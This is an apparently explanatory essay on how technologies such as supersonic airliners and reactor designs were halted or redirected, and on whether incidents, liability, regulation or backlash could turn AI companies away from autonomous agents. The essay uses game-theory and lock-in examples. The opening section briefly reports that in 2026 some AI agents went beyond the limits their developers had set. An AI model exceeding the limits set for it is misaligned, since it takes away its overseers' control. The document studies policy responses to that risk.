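# Technologies that were halted or redirected, and what they suggest about turning AI away from autonomous agents

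## What it means to halt or redirect a technology

People have halted or restricted some technologies that looked set to spread. Airlines gave up supersonic passenger flight, several countries stopped ordering nuclear power stations, governments renounced biological weapons, and scientists and legislators have kept heritable gene editing out of ordinary medicine. Historians, economists and policy researchers study what stopped each technology, some now with artificial intelligence (AI) in mind. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay from a legal forum's debate on the long-term future, argued that people have delayed, abandoned or never built a surprising number of promising technologies that many contemporaries thought inevitable. The leading AI companies put much of their effort into autonomous agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little human approval, and in 2026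 some of these agents went beyond the limits their developers had set. The more specific question for AI is now whether accidents, lawsuits, laws or public anger could turn the companies towards another kind of AI.

### Four outcomes

A technology is halted when its development or use stops for years even though someone could still pursue it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all considered radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust over enemy ground. All three abandoned the idea, although an attempt to ban such weapons by treaty had failed and the physics was still available.

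A delay means only that a technology arrives later than it could have. Investors in England avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Some delays are deliberate, such as a moratorium, which is an agreed or imposed stop meant to last until a set date or until a stated condition is met. A long delay looks the same as a halt until it ends, so a claim that a technology has halted can cover only the years up to the time of writing.

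Redirection means moving effort and money from one form of a technology to another that serves a similar purpose. Manufacturers gave up chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerator and spray-can gases that damage the ozone layer, and people kept their refrigerators because other chemicals could do the cooling. Redirection needs a substitute that gives users most of what the restricted technology gave them. Redirection is the outcome most at issue with agents, since companies could stop building them and still build AI.

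Commercial failure can look like any of these. Around 1900 electric cars held a large share of the American market, and then they nearly vanished. In some accounts the cause was taste, as buyers came to see the petrol engine as manlier and dreamed of touring the countryside. A simpler explanation is that batteries could not match a tank of petrol until recently. If that is right, nobody chose to hold back, and we can learn little about restraint from the case.

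Restraint is one reason a technology may be halted. An actor shows restraint when it is able to pursue a technology, has good reason to, and chooses not to. A halt may also come from a rule that leaves the actor no choice, or from a lack of customers.

### Agents, and AI that is not an agent

An autonomous agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and carrying out actions with little human approval. For example, a programmer whose software fails a test can paste the error message into a chatbot, read the explanation and repair the code herself. Or she can give the job to an agent, which opens the files, changes a line, runs the test, reads the new error and tries again until the test passes. Both products may use the same language model, but with the chatbot, she makes every change to the code.

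Agency comes in degrees. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compared seven definitions from computer science and identified four properties that vary between systems: autonomy, efficacy (roughly, how much the system can change its surroundings), goal complexity, and generality. A driverless taxi has high autonomy because it acts alone, but low generality because it can only drive. A law against "agents" would therefore have to set a limit on each property. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that without these gradations, rules would hold very different systems to the same standards.

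"Autonomy" has two meanings in this literature. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use it for acting without step-by-step direction from outside. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 scholarly works, reports that many other writers follow the definition in Russell and Norvig's textbook, under which a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge rather than its own observation and learning. A rule that a person must approve every payment reduces autonomy in the first sense but not the second, because it doesn't change what the system learned in training.

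Non-agentic AI is built to predict, explain or answer questions rather than to pursue goals by acting in the world. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They trace a system's agency to its intelligence, its goal-directedness and its "affordances", the range of actions open to it. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain what it observes and assign probabilities to its explanations. They concede that someone could repeatedly ask such a system what to do next to reach a goal, carry out the answer and feed back the result, and that the loop as a whole would be an agent. Redirecting AI away from agents therefore has to address how people use models as well as how companies design them.

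### How training turned towards long tasks

Early agents were ordinary language models prompted with handwritten instructions. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) includes *ReAct*, a 2022 framework, as one example, and describes how researchers later moved to training the behaviour into the model itself. They mainly use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and its developers adjust it towards behaviour that earns reward.

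Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at AI companies and at start-ups that build training tasks, and they explain the procedure in a newsletter post for the research group Epoch AI. The developer gives the model a task and a set of permitted actions. For example, the model might be asked to produce a table of revenue by region by clicking and typing in a copy of a spreadsheet program. The model makes many attempts, and a grader, usually automatic, scores each result by comparing it with a reference solution. The developer's software then changes the model's internal weights to make the successful strategies more likely. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, the scores don't show which strategies work better, and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore want tasks that the model completes only some of the time, and they need harder ones as it improves.

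Reinforcement learning does not by itself produce an agent. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, set the older and newer forms side by side. In the older form an episode lasts one step: the model receives a prompt, gives a response *a*, and collects a reward r(a). Training maximises the expected reward, E[r(a)]. In the agentic form the model sees only part of its surroundings, takes an action, observes what changed, and acts again. Training now maximises

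E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ], summed over the steps t = 0 to T − 1,

where sₜ is the state of the surroundings at step t, aₜ is the action, R is the reward for that step, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Often R is zero until the task is complete. An action that earns nothing when the model takes it can still score well because of what it makes possible twenty steps later, and this is how planning gets into the model. It also means that a company could go on using reinforcement learning for single answers, such as solutions to mathematics problems, and forgo it for long tasks.

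Companies have gone the other way, for reasons of performance and money. The industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) attribute the major recent capability gains to more computing power for reinforcement learning. Barber and Denain's interviewees saw mathematics giving way to coding and office work, and tasks growing longer. A single task typically costs $200 to $2,000 to build. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI*, an analysis from November 2026, describes coding agents as the biggest source of business in the second phase of competition between the model-makers. Goldman Sachs, which is not neutral because it is the lead bank on Anthropic's share sale, expected the company to take in $53 billion in 2026, more than ten times the year before. Bengio and colleagues also point to rivalry between states and people's tendency to believe that whatever serves their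 interests is right.

Kharazian (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, looked for signs of autonomous agents in AI use by business customers of Ramp, a corporate-card company. If agents worked around the clock, Sunday would account for about a seventh of the week's AI use. Its share was 9.8 per cent in late 2025 and had fallen to 6.3 per cent by the third quarter of 2026, close to the share for ordinary card purchases. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most of the work. The figures are better evidence that employees start the work than that they supervise it, since an agent that someone starts on Tuesday morning and ignores until evening would leave the same weekly pattern. Still, they suggest that much of the business that a restriction on agents would threaten does not exist yet, which makes the restriction easier to impose now than later.

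### Four mechanisms

Incidents are accidents, attacks and near misses that change what people believe about a technology's dangers. Their most direct effect is on engineers, who look for the fault and repair the design, add a safeguard or stop the work. An incident can also strengthen a technology if the repair is cheap and the next version is safer. For an incident to lead to more than a repair, someone with power over money or law usually has to respond.

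Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Courts decide who owes what, and insurers anticipate those decisions when they set premiums, impose conditions or refuse cover. A company may drop a product because of its insurer's response alone, years before any court rules. With AI agents, it is hard to say who caused the harm. The developer trained the model, another firm may have connected it to a payment system, and a user gave the instruction. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel list how to assign responsibility for agents' actions among the questions that governance still has to address.

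Regulation means binding rules, such as bans, licences, technical standards and reporting duties, written by legislators or an agency they authorise. A rule can take effect before anyone is harmed. It can also treat two forms of a technology differently, which makes it an obvious tool for redirection if the rule-makers can define the difference. Some rules stop a technology without banning it, because meeting the standard makes the product too expensive for customers to buy.

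Public backlash is organised or widespread opposition that reaches decision-makers through protest, votes or lost sales. For now, a consumer boycott seems likely to have little effect on revenue from AI agents. Hindustan Times reports that a few large firms account for an unusually high share of agent sales, and that the heaviest users inside them are nearly always software engineers. A few dozen corporate buyers might reduce that revenue if they decided to stop buying agents.

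In real cases these mechanisms overlap. For example, an accident brings out protesters, a legislature tightens the licensing rules, insurers withdraw, and historians later disagree about which of these was the main cause.

### What would have happened anyway

To untangle such a case, we can ask what would have happened to the technology without the event or rule in question. In practice this means checking whether high cost, weak demand or a better substitute was already ending it. This check can easily go wrong, as an invented example shows.

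Suppose a country's shipyards build a new type of fast ferry, and each ferry takes three years from order to launch. In year 3 the government starts opening road bridges on the busiest crossings. In December of year 5 a ferry sinks, killing many people, and in year 6 parliament bans new ones.

| Year | Ferries ordered | Ferries launched |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 |
| 2 | 38 | 0 |
| 3 | 21 | 0 |
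| 4 | 9 | 40 |
| 5 (sinking in December) | 3 | 38 |
| 6 (ban) | 0 | 21 |
| 7 | 0 | 9 |
| 8 | 0 | 3 |

Bridges ended the ferry boom. Orders had fallen by more than nine-tenths before the ship sank, but launches held up until then because the yards went on to finish every ferry they had already sold. Launches collapsed straight after the sinking, and that timing, together with the ban, makes the sinking look like the cause.

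The sinking may still have had an effect. Three orders a year might have kept one yard open, and fuel prices or a new route might have revived demand in year 10, when the ban was still in force. An accident like this can turn a slump into a halt. To find out whether it did, a historian would look for cancelled orders, a jump in the cost of insurance or licences, and above all a neighbouring country with the same bridges but no sinking.

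The research group AI Impacts uses a similar test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases where an actor could have expected substantial value from a technology but passed it up out of concern for harms that would not directly fall on that actor. The ferry yards fail this test because there was little value left to gain. This strict test leaves out much that matters for AI policy. Liability makes harm to others expensive for whoever causes it, so a company that drops a product for fear of lawsuits does not meet the test, even though the law stopped it.

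No single kind of evidence can settle the counterfactual for AI. Theory can identify pressures that make a stop unstable, such as rivalry between states, but not how often stops happen. A case history built from order books and minutes can establish the sequence of events and sometimes the motives, but one case rarely shows which of its features mattered. Collections of cases cover more ground, but their samples are skewed. AI Impacts finds its candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching the literature, so its list can't be used to calculate a success rate, and technologies that were never built leave few records. Statistical studies, such as those of firms before and after a change in liability law, come closest to measuring what would have happened otherwise, but only for the industries and the size of change they cover. The recent conduct of AI companies is direct evidence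 about the right actors, but it covers a very short time, and a pause of some weeks is weak evidence of what they would do over years. Laws are stronger evidence than polls once they are enforced, because poll respondents give up nothing by stating an opinion. A working prototype of a non-agentic AI could prove that an alternative is possible, but it would become a substitute only if the people who now pay for agents were willing to use it.

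## Theories of why technologies cannot be stopped, and the replies

Some arguments for inevitability are about what people will be able to do in the very long run, and these are compatible with a halt that lasts fifty years. Arguments that no company or state can risk falling behind its rivals are much harder to reconcile with such a halt. Others are about timing, and imply that a technology becomes too hard to stop quite early.

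### The completion conjecture

The broadest claim is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He reasoned that neglecting a line of research only delays it, because instruments and general understanding go on improving until the neglected technology takes very little effort to develop, or until someone reaches the same capability by another route. For example, a country might refuse to fund work on making viruses while its medical laboratories make DNA synthesis cheaper every year.

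Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research in general continues. The second case is a permanent halt, so citing the conjecture as proof that permanent halts are impossible is circular.

Even if the conjecture is true, it implies less than people often assume. It does not predict when a capability will arrive. Bostrom also says that obtaining a capability does not mean using it, and that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive. The conjecture is also about capabilities, and several technologies may provide the same one. The capability companies want from autonomous agents is completing long tasks. If non-agentic AI could do most of that work with a person approving each step,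 agents could be rare even if the conjecture is true.

### Selection by competition

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, argues that competition can make people adopt technologies that many of them would rather do without. In his academic work he called this idea military-economic adaptationism. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, in 2025 that a group can ignore a new technology, but if another group gains an advantage by using it, the first eventually has to adopt it too or lose its resources to the second. A technology can spread this way even if nobody wants the overall result. Dafoe gives the example of the agricultural revolution, when farming spread even though it probably left the median person in worse health.

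Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that countries adopt new technology to avoid being open to attack or coercion, and that more competition between states makes leaders more willing to pass policies that speed adoption. This supports Dafoe's mechanism, though states may still be able to resist the pressure to adopt.

The main opposition came from historians and sociologists called social constructivists. They studied how particular machines came about and found rival designs, dead ends and people making choices. Some object that describing AI as inevitable deprives citizens of the chance to imagine it differently. Dafoe replies that reformers need to know where they will meet resistance so that they can put their effort where it will have a lasting effect. He also thinks both schools may be right at different scales, since individual decisions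 matter a great deal in the history of one machine, while competition matters more over centuries and continents. A twenty-year halt in one industry falls somewhere between these scales, and neither school has a clear prediction for it.

Competition also favours a technology only so far as the adopter comes out ahead. A firm whose agent saves a million dollars in wages but causes two million dollars of damage to strangers has an advantage if the strangers bear the loss. If a court makes the firm pay for the damage, competition discourages firms from using the agent.

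### A race between two companies

A simple game with invented payoffs helps show when competition forces everyone to build. Suppose two companies each decide whether to build autonomous agents or hold back and sell only non-agentic AI. If both hold back, each earns 6. If only one builds, it earns 10 and its rival earns nothing. If both build, competition removes most of the gain and each earns 3.

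Building is then the better choice whatever the rival does. A company that builds earns 10 instead of 6 if its rival holds back, and 3 instead of 0 if its rival builds. So both companies build and earn 3 each, although each would have earned 6 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The next table shows one company's payoffs under various changes. An outcome is stable if neither company would gain by changing only its own choice.

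| Change to the game | Both hold back | Builds alone | Holds back alone | Both build | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 10 | 0 | 3 | Both build |
| Verification with a 60% chance of detection | 6 | 5.8 | 1.8 | 3 | Both hold back, or both build |
| Lower prize | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Both hold back, or both build |
| Lower prize and a substitute that sells | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 | Both hold back |
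| Expected loss of 5 to each company if anyone builds | 6 | 5 | −5 | −2 | Both hold back, or both build |
| Expected loss of 5 to each company for every builder | 6 | 5 | −5 | −7 | Both hold back |

Verification removes the cheat's head start. If inspectors discover a secret project early, the rival starts building as well and both earn 3. If the chance of detection is q, a cheat can expect to earn 10(1 − q) + 3q, or 10 − 7q. This is less than the 6 earned by complying once q is above 4/7, about 57 per cent. A fine of 5 for anyone caught lowers the required chance to a third. Inspection can therefore deter cheating even if it misses some projects, provided it finds the others early enough for the rival to catch up.

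Liability, insurance premiums or taxes can reduce the prize by making agents less profitable. In the table, they reduce the lone builder's payoff to 5, so a company no longer gains by breaking an agreement. But a company that expects its rival to build will still build, because a payoff of 1 is better than 0. A substitute removes this problem if a company earns more from it, while its rival builds agents, than it would by building agents too.

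Whether fear of a disaster deters a company from building agents depends on how much its own project adds to the danger. Suppose a company gains 3 by building agents alongside a rival and nothing by holding back, and the first project brings each company an expected loss of 5. If a second project adds no danger, a company whose rival has already built does better to join in, because it ends up with −2 rather than −5. If a second project adds as much danger as the first, joining leaves the company with −7, and it does better to hold back. The common defence that a rival will build the technology anyway therefore assumes that one's own project adds little to the danger.

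### Whether Chinese companies would take over

In the game, the two companies are independent, so one can continue at full speed after the other stops. In late 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated how far this is true of American and Chinese AI. It put Chinese models six to seven months behind American ones, and said they would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not follow American work.

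The estimate has two main inputs. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of about seven months between public releases. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, started from computing power. The top American companies have access to about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, and on past trends this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimated that Chinese companies shorten this lead by about six and a half months through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

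The ChinaTalk article suggests that the true benefit of following is somewhat larger, because a company a few months behind can also buy older training tasks cheaply, copy proven methods and hear about promising ideas. The article prefers the term "drafting", from cycling, where a rider behind the leader meets less wind. It predicts that limits on American companies' computing power, or on their use of AI to automate research, would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it. Holding finished models back longer before release might not narrow the gap at all, since Chinese companies would have to wait longer for something to copy.

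The estimate depends heavily on how computing power is converted into months. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so if it gives a lead of 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three months. American companies could then give up half their computing power and lose about three months of the 13. The evidence on distillation is thin, as the author acknowledges, and comes partly from experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The estimate also assumes that Chinese companies don't make up for scarce chips with better algorithms. On the other hand, American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, and the author's adjustment for this would put the real gap nearer nine months than seven.

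Chinese companies may depend on American models more for agents than for AI in general. Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that the Chinese company MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of some 16 million exchanges in Chinese distillation campaigns, and that MiniMax had concentrated on agentic coding. Hiding a model's reasoning gives only partial protection, because a customer can still see which files an agent edits and which tests it runs. If American companies turned away from agents, their Chinese rivals would lose many of the examples they now learn from.

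The estimate is a good reason to doubt that a rival would carry on at the same speed, but it is much weaker support for a long unilateral halt. A Chinese company that is seven months behind can keep working without anyone to follow, and even at a slower pace it would eventually pass a competitor that had stopped. The estimate also doesn't support a halt by a single American company, since its nearest competitors are other American companies with plenty of chips.

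### Control before and after the harm is known

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a problem of timing in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people could easily change it, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, firms have invested, workers have trained and other products depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive. Unlike Dafoe's argument, the Collingridge dilemma would apply even to a country with no rivals.

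Collingridge did not conclude that control was hopeless. He advised decision-makers to prefer technologies that they could easily correct later, and to keep alternatives available while they were still learning. People can also recognize a technology's risks before it becomes hard to change. The 2026 warnings about agents came before most businesses depended on agents, if Kharazian's spending data are a guide.

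### Lock-in, worked with numbers

The economist W. Brian Arthur explained how the second half of the dilemma can come about. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), he modelled two technologies that both improve as more people adopt them, because makers learn from use and users often benefit when others adopt the same technology. For instance, a track gauge is more useful to a railway when connecting lines have the same one (*Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on economic history).

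Buyers in the model arrive one at a time in random order. Half naturally prefer technology A and half prefer B. Each buyer compares a + r·n(A) with b + r·n(B), where a and b are what each technology is worth to that buyer without any earlier adopters, n(A) and n(B) are the numbers of earlier adopters, and r is the value each earlier adopter adds.

Suppose buyers choose between A, an AI agent, and B, an adviser whose suggestions employees carry out themselves. A tool is worth 10 to a buyer who prefers it and 5 to one who doesn't, plus 2 for each buyer who has already adopted it. Here is one possible sequence.

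| Buyer | Naturally prefers | Worth of A | Worth of B | Buys | A's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 5 | A | 1 |
| 2 | B | 7 | 10 | B | 0 |
| 3 | A | 12 | 7 | A | 1 |
| 4 | A | 14 | 7 | A | 2 |
| 5 | B | 11 | 12 | B | 1 |
| 6 | A | 16 | 9 | A | 2 |
| 7 | A | 18 | 9 | A | 3 |
| 8 | B | 15 | 14 | A | 4 |

The eighth buyer prefers the adviser (B) but buys the agent (A). Every later buyer also chooses A, because its lead of 3 adds 6 to its relative worth, while a natural preference for B adds only 5 to B's, so the market has locked in. The two tools were equally good, and B would have won if more of the early buyers had happened to prefer it. Each tool starts with an even chance of winning, but if the first buyer chooses A, its chance rises to two-thirds.

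If sales continue until A has 22 adopters and B still has 2, a government can reverse A's lead by subsidising B. To a buyer who naturally prefers A, A is now worth 54 and B is worth 9, so the first subsidy has to be just over 45. Each later subsidy can be 2 smaller than the one before, down to just over 1. After 23 subsidised buyers, B leads by 3 and needs no more subsidy. The total is 1 + 3 + … + 45, or 529. Had the government acted when A's lead was 3, six subsidies totalling 36 would have been enough. In this example the cost is (A's lead + 3)², so once the lead is large, doubling it almost quadruples the cost.

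A tax on A would have to start at the same 45, five-sixths of what A is worth to the buyers who like it best. It would cost the government nothing, but those buyers would have to accept a tool worth 9 to them instead of one worth 54. A ban also works if it lasts long enough. If the government lifts it after 17 buyers, A still leads by 3 and everyone goes back to A. If the ban lasts for 18 buyers, the lead falls to 2, and people who naturally prefer B start choosing it again. If it lasts for 23, the market locks in to B. A moratorium that ends too early can therefore have no effect on which technology wins.

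Arthur (1983) acknowledged the model's simplifications in the earlier working paper that introduced it, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. Buyers cannot wait, no company owns or prices either technology, and each adopter adds as much value as the one before. The last assumption affects the cost of a reversal most. If the gains stop after a technology's tenth adopter, the first subsidy falls from 45 to 21, and the number of subsidised buyers needed to bring back those who prefer B falls from 18 to six. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that people probably overstate many claims of this sort about technology.

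AI agents and advisers can share a language model, so some of what companies learn from one carries over to the other. Firms also build training tasks, connections to other software and office routines around agents, and these carry over less well. This suggests a moderate lock-in to agents that grows with use, but nobody has measured it.

The economist Robin Cowan applied the theory to nuclear reactors in a 1990 article. Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to carry away heat and to slow neutrons. Other designs used heavy water, or gas and graphite, and some engineers thought them better. Cowan attributed light water's dominance largely to the United States Navy, which chose it early for submarines and paid for its development. Light water had a long head start when electricity companies wanted reactors, and it was entrenched by the time the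 alternatives were ready.

The history fits Arthur's model well, although no one can say how the other designs would have done with the Navy's money. Lock-in was also incomplete, since Canada kept building heavy-water reactors. And a lead over other designs did not protect American manufacturers when customers stopped ordering reactors. AI agents could likewise have a locked-in lead over non-agentic AI and still lose business if insurers, courts or buyers turned against them.

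### Belief in inevitability as a cause

People who think a technology cannot be stopped behave differently from people who think it can. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) cites the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who observed that when influential people believe in technological determinism, their belief has real consequences whether or not it is true. The article's main example is the letter Albert Einstein signed in 1939 to warn President Roosevelt about atomic bombs. The letter helped start an American programme to build the weapon before Germany did, but Germany never mounted a sustained effort.

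The race game can be used to quantify this. In the version with a lower prize, both companies may hold back or both may build. If a company believes that its rival will build with probability p, holding back is worth 6(1 − p) and building is worth 5(1 − p) + p, so holding back is better only if p is below one half. Two companies with identical payoffs will therefore both build if each thinks the other probably will, and each can then point to the other as proof that it was right. Expectations can also be self-fulfilling in Arthur's model. If buyers also gain from later adopters, a first buyer that naturally prefers B but expects A to end up three adopters ahead will choose A at once, since 5 + 6 is more than 10. Arthur found that rational expectations about later buyers can make lock-in worse.

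Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, argued in a 2022 essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, that people worried about AI had largely dismissed slowing it down without giving the idea serious thought. She also questioned the comparison with an arms race, because a company gains nothing by being first to build a system that kills everyone. That objection is strongest for those who expect such a disaster. A company that expects only occasional expensive accidents may still think racing is worthwhile.

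Matthijs Maas argues in his Verfassungsblog essay that the historical record makes people too pessimistic about stopping technologies. People remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties more easily than projects that governments abandoned, and they may assume that any abandoned project they do recall would never have worked. He says that states have shown more restraint than one would expect from their rational interests. He does not claim that AI will be easy to restrain. Past restraint often involved technologies that had a single institution in charge, or that took a long and uncertain time to develop with nothing to sell along the way, whereas AI has several competing developers and products that already make money.

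Changing people's beliefs can only help where holding back is already a stable outcome. In the original game, where the prize is 10, a company builds even if it is certain that its rival will not. Reassurance about the rival becomes useful once verification, liability or a good substitute changes what each side stands to gain.

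## Case history: civil supersonic transport

In the early 1960s many airlines, manufacturers and governments expected supersonic airliners to replace the jets then in service, and rivalry led governments to start programmes to build them. In November 1962 Britain and France signed a treaty to develop Concorde together and share costs and revenue equally. The treaty included no way for either country to withdraw alone. On 4 June 1963 the American airline Pan Am announced that it had taken options on six Concordes, which reserved places in the production queue without committing it to buy. President Kennedy announced an American supersonic transport (SST) programme the next day.

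The American aircraft was meant to carry well over 200 passengers at about 1,800 miles an hour, while Concorde carried about 100 at 1,350. The Federal Aviation Agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), ran the programme, and the government paid most of the development cost, hoping to recover it through royalties. Boeing won the design contest at the end of 1966 with wings that swung back in flight, but the wings proved too heavy and complex. Airlines had ordered 122 aircraft, according to HistoryLink, an online encyclopedia of Washington State history.

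### Why flying higher does not remove the boom

An aircraft flying slower than sound sends pressure waves ahead of it, so the air starts to move aside before the aircraft arrives. Above the speed of sound, the waves cannot get ahead, so they pile up into shock waves. *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (FAA, 2026) explains that shock waves from different parts of the aircraft merge on the way down into two, one from the nose and one from the tail. People on the ground hear a sonic boom, a crack like thunder. The aircraft makes the boom for as long as it flies faster than sound, so everyone along the route hears it.

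Planners expected an SST in cruise to raise the air pressure on the ground by up to 1.5 pounds per square foot (psf). Normal air pressure is about 2,100 psf, so the change is tiny, but it arrives within a few thousandths of a second and can rattle a house.

For a heavy aircraft, the extra pressure on the ground, Δp, falls with the aircraft's height h roughly as

Δp ∝ h^(−3/4).

Climbing from 60,000 to 66,000 feet weakens the boom by only about 7 per cent, from 1.5 to 1.4 pounds per square foot. To halve the boom, the aircraft would have to fly at about 150,000 feet, where the air is too thin for an airliner. Climbing also exposes more people to the boom. By a common rule of thumb, people hear it across a strip one mile wide for every 1,000 feet of altitude. A 2,500-mile flight across the United States at 60,000 feet would therefore be heard over about 150,000 square miles.

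### Six months of booms over Oklahoma City

The FAA had Air Force jets fly faster than sound over Oklahoma City from 3 February to 30 July 1964 to find out how much sonic boom people would accept. The flights imitated an airline schedule, with eight booms a day in the morning and early afternoon, and produced 1,253 booms in all. *Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area* (Borsky, 1965) reported on three rounds of interviews with almost 3,000 residents. The interviewers presented the survey as a general one about living in the area, and most people brought up the booms before anyone asked.

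| Period in 1964 | Typical boom under the flight path (psf) | Seriously annoyed | Felt like complaining | Thought they could accept eight booms a day indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February to 19 April | 1.13 | 37% | 16% | 91% |
| 20 April to 14 June | 1.23 | 44% | 23% | 81% |
| 15 June to 25 July | 1.60 | 56% | 22% | 73% |

By the end, 27 per cent said they could not accept the booms, though nobody had tested any at night. These percentages exclude the 29 per cent of residents who thought it wrong to complain even when annoyed, because Borsky suspected they were hiding their annoyance. Even if all of them could have accepted the booms, about 19 per cent of the whole sample could not.

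Borsky attributed most of the growing annoyance to stronger booms. He compared neighbourhoods at different distances from the flight path that had received equally strong booms at different times, and found nearly the same annoyance in each. The figures on acceptance fit this explanation less well. Between the first and second periods the booms grew only 9 per cent stronger, but the share of residents who could not accept them doubled. A commentary printed with the study also noted that the FAA had weakened the booms for part of July without any apparent effect on public reaction. Some residents may have grown tired of the booms.

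Oklahoma City residents made 655 complaints in the first week of the sonic boom tests, even though the city had strong ties to aviation. One in four jobs there was in aircraft manufacturing, and the Chamber of Commerce held a celebratory dinner when the FAA chose the city, according to Slate's *Oklahoma City sonic boom tests terrified residents in 1964* (2014). But people with a personal or family connection to aviation were no less annoyed than their neighbours, so we can't assume that a city without aircraft factories would have been much angrier. Beliefs about the project made a larger difference. At the end of the test, 92 per cent of people who thought the SST essential, local booms necessary and damage unlikely could accept the booms, compared with 57 per cent of those with the least favourable beliefs.

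The FAA received about 12,400 calls and 4,530 damage claims. Many more people were annoyed than complained, since 70 per cent of residents did not know where to complain and only about one in twelve annoyed people did so. The damage was smaller than the number of claims suggests. Engineers found little more than hairline cracks in the paint of the houses they monitored, and the government paid only 229 claimants, about $56 each on average, according to Jalopnik's *Why The Air Force Bombarded Oklahoma City With Sonic Booms*. The flights lasted almost exactly six months, which Borsky says was the length the FAA had publicised, although Jalopnik reports that public anger ended the test early.

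Supporters of the SST could cite the 73 per cent, and opponents could cite the 27 per cent. A national network of routes would have exposed many cities to sonic booms, and a quarter of their residents would have been a large group of voters.

### From protest to the votes of 1971

William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967. The league had only a few thousand members, but it bought newspaper advertisements, wrote to journalists and members of Congress, and published a cheap paperback handbook. By 1970 the Sierra Club and other national environmental groups had joined the campaign.

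The FAA conceded on the sonic boom quite early, proposing in April 1970 to ban civil supersonic flight over land. This allowed supporters to promise that Americans would not hear the SST in cruise. But opponents had other objections, and they continued the campaign with more emphasis on airport noise, damage to the upper atmosphere and the cost to taxpayers. Economists as far apart as Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson opposed the subsidy.

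Concerns about ozone came late in the debate over the SST. In March 1971 James McDonald, an atmospheric physicist, told a House committee that water vapour from a large SST fleet could thin the ozone layer and cause thousands of extra skin cancers a year. Some congressmen ridiculed him because he also studied UFO reports. The chemist Harold Johnston made a stronger case based on nitrogen oxides in the exhaust, but published it in August, after Congress had decided. Ozone therefore probably had little influence on the votes, though the research helped prepare scientists for the later dispute over chlorofluorocarbons.

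Congress needed several votes to end the programme. The Senate voted 52–41 against funding it in December 1970, but negotiators from the two chambers restored the money. The House accepted their compromise, but the Senate killed it on 29 December, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *A Note About the Fiscal 1971 Act* (2023). Congress then kept the programme going until the end of March while it prepared a separate vote.

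On 18 March 1971 the House voted to delete $134 million for the prototypes. The League of Conservation Voters' *SST I* (1971) gives the result as 217–204, while The Harvard Crimson's headline was *House Votes Down SST, 218-204*. President Nixon was reportedly telephoning wavering senators before their vote on 24 March (NZPA-Reuter, *Fate of S.S.T. in balance*). The Senate voted 51–46 against restoring the money.

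In May the House reversed itself and voted 201–195 to continue the programme (Voteview, *92nd Congress > House > Vote 51*). The interruption had lasted less than two months, but it had made the programme harder to save, because Boeing had stopped work and its chairman said restarting would cost at least another $500 million. The Senate rejected the revival by 58–37 and then voted 92–3 to pay off the manufacturers and airlines that had invested, according to The Press' *S.S.T. Vote* (1971).

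In his *Statement About House Approval of Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program*, Nixon had promised that production would not begin until all environmental concerns had been "thoroughly satisfied". Congress stopped the aircraft before Boeing had finished a prototype. Collingridge thought control was easiest at this early stage. The opponents succeeded although much of the evidence about harm was still uncertain.

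### Whether cost would have stopped it anyway

The FAA finalised its ban on civil supersonic flight over land in March 1973. Congress had ended the American programme two years earlier, so the final rule can't have caused that decision, although airlines had known what to expect since the FAA proposed the ban in 1970. The ban mattered more to Concorde, because it ruled out supersonic flights between New York and Los Angeles.

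Concorde also had a serious cost problem. Shock waves create drag as well as noise. At twice the speed of sound, Concorde produced about seven pounds of lift for each pound of drag, compared with about 17 for a Boeing 747 in normal cruise. Concorde burned about 75 tonnes of fuel on a flight from London to New York, or three-quarters of a tonne for each of its 100 seats. An early 747 burned about as much in total but had nearly four times as many seats.

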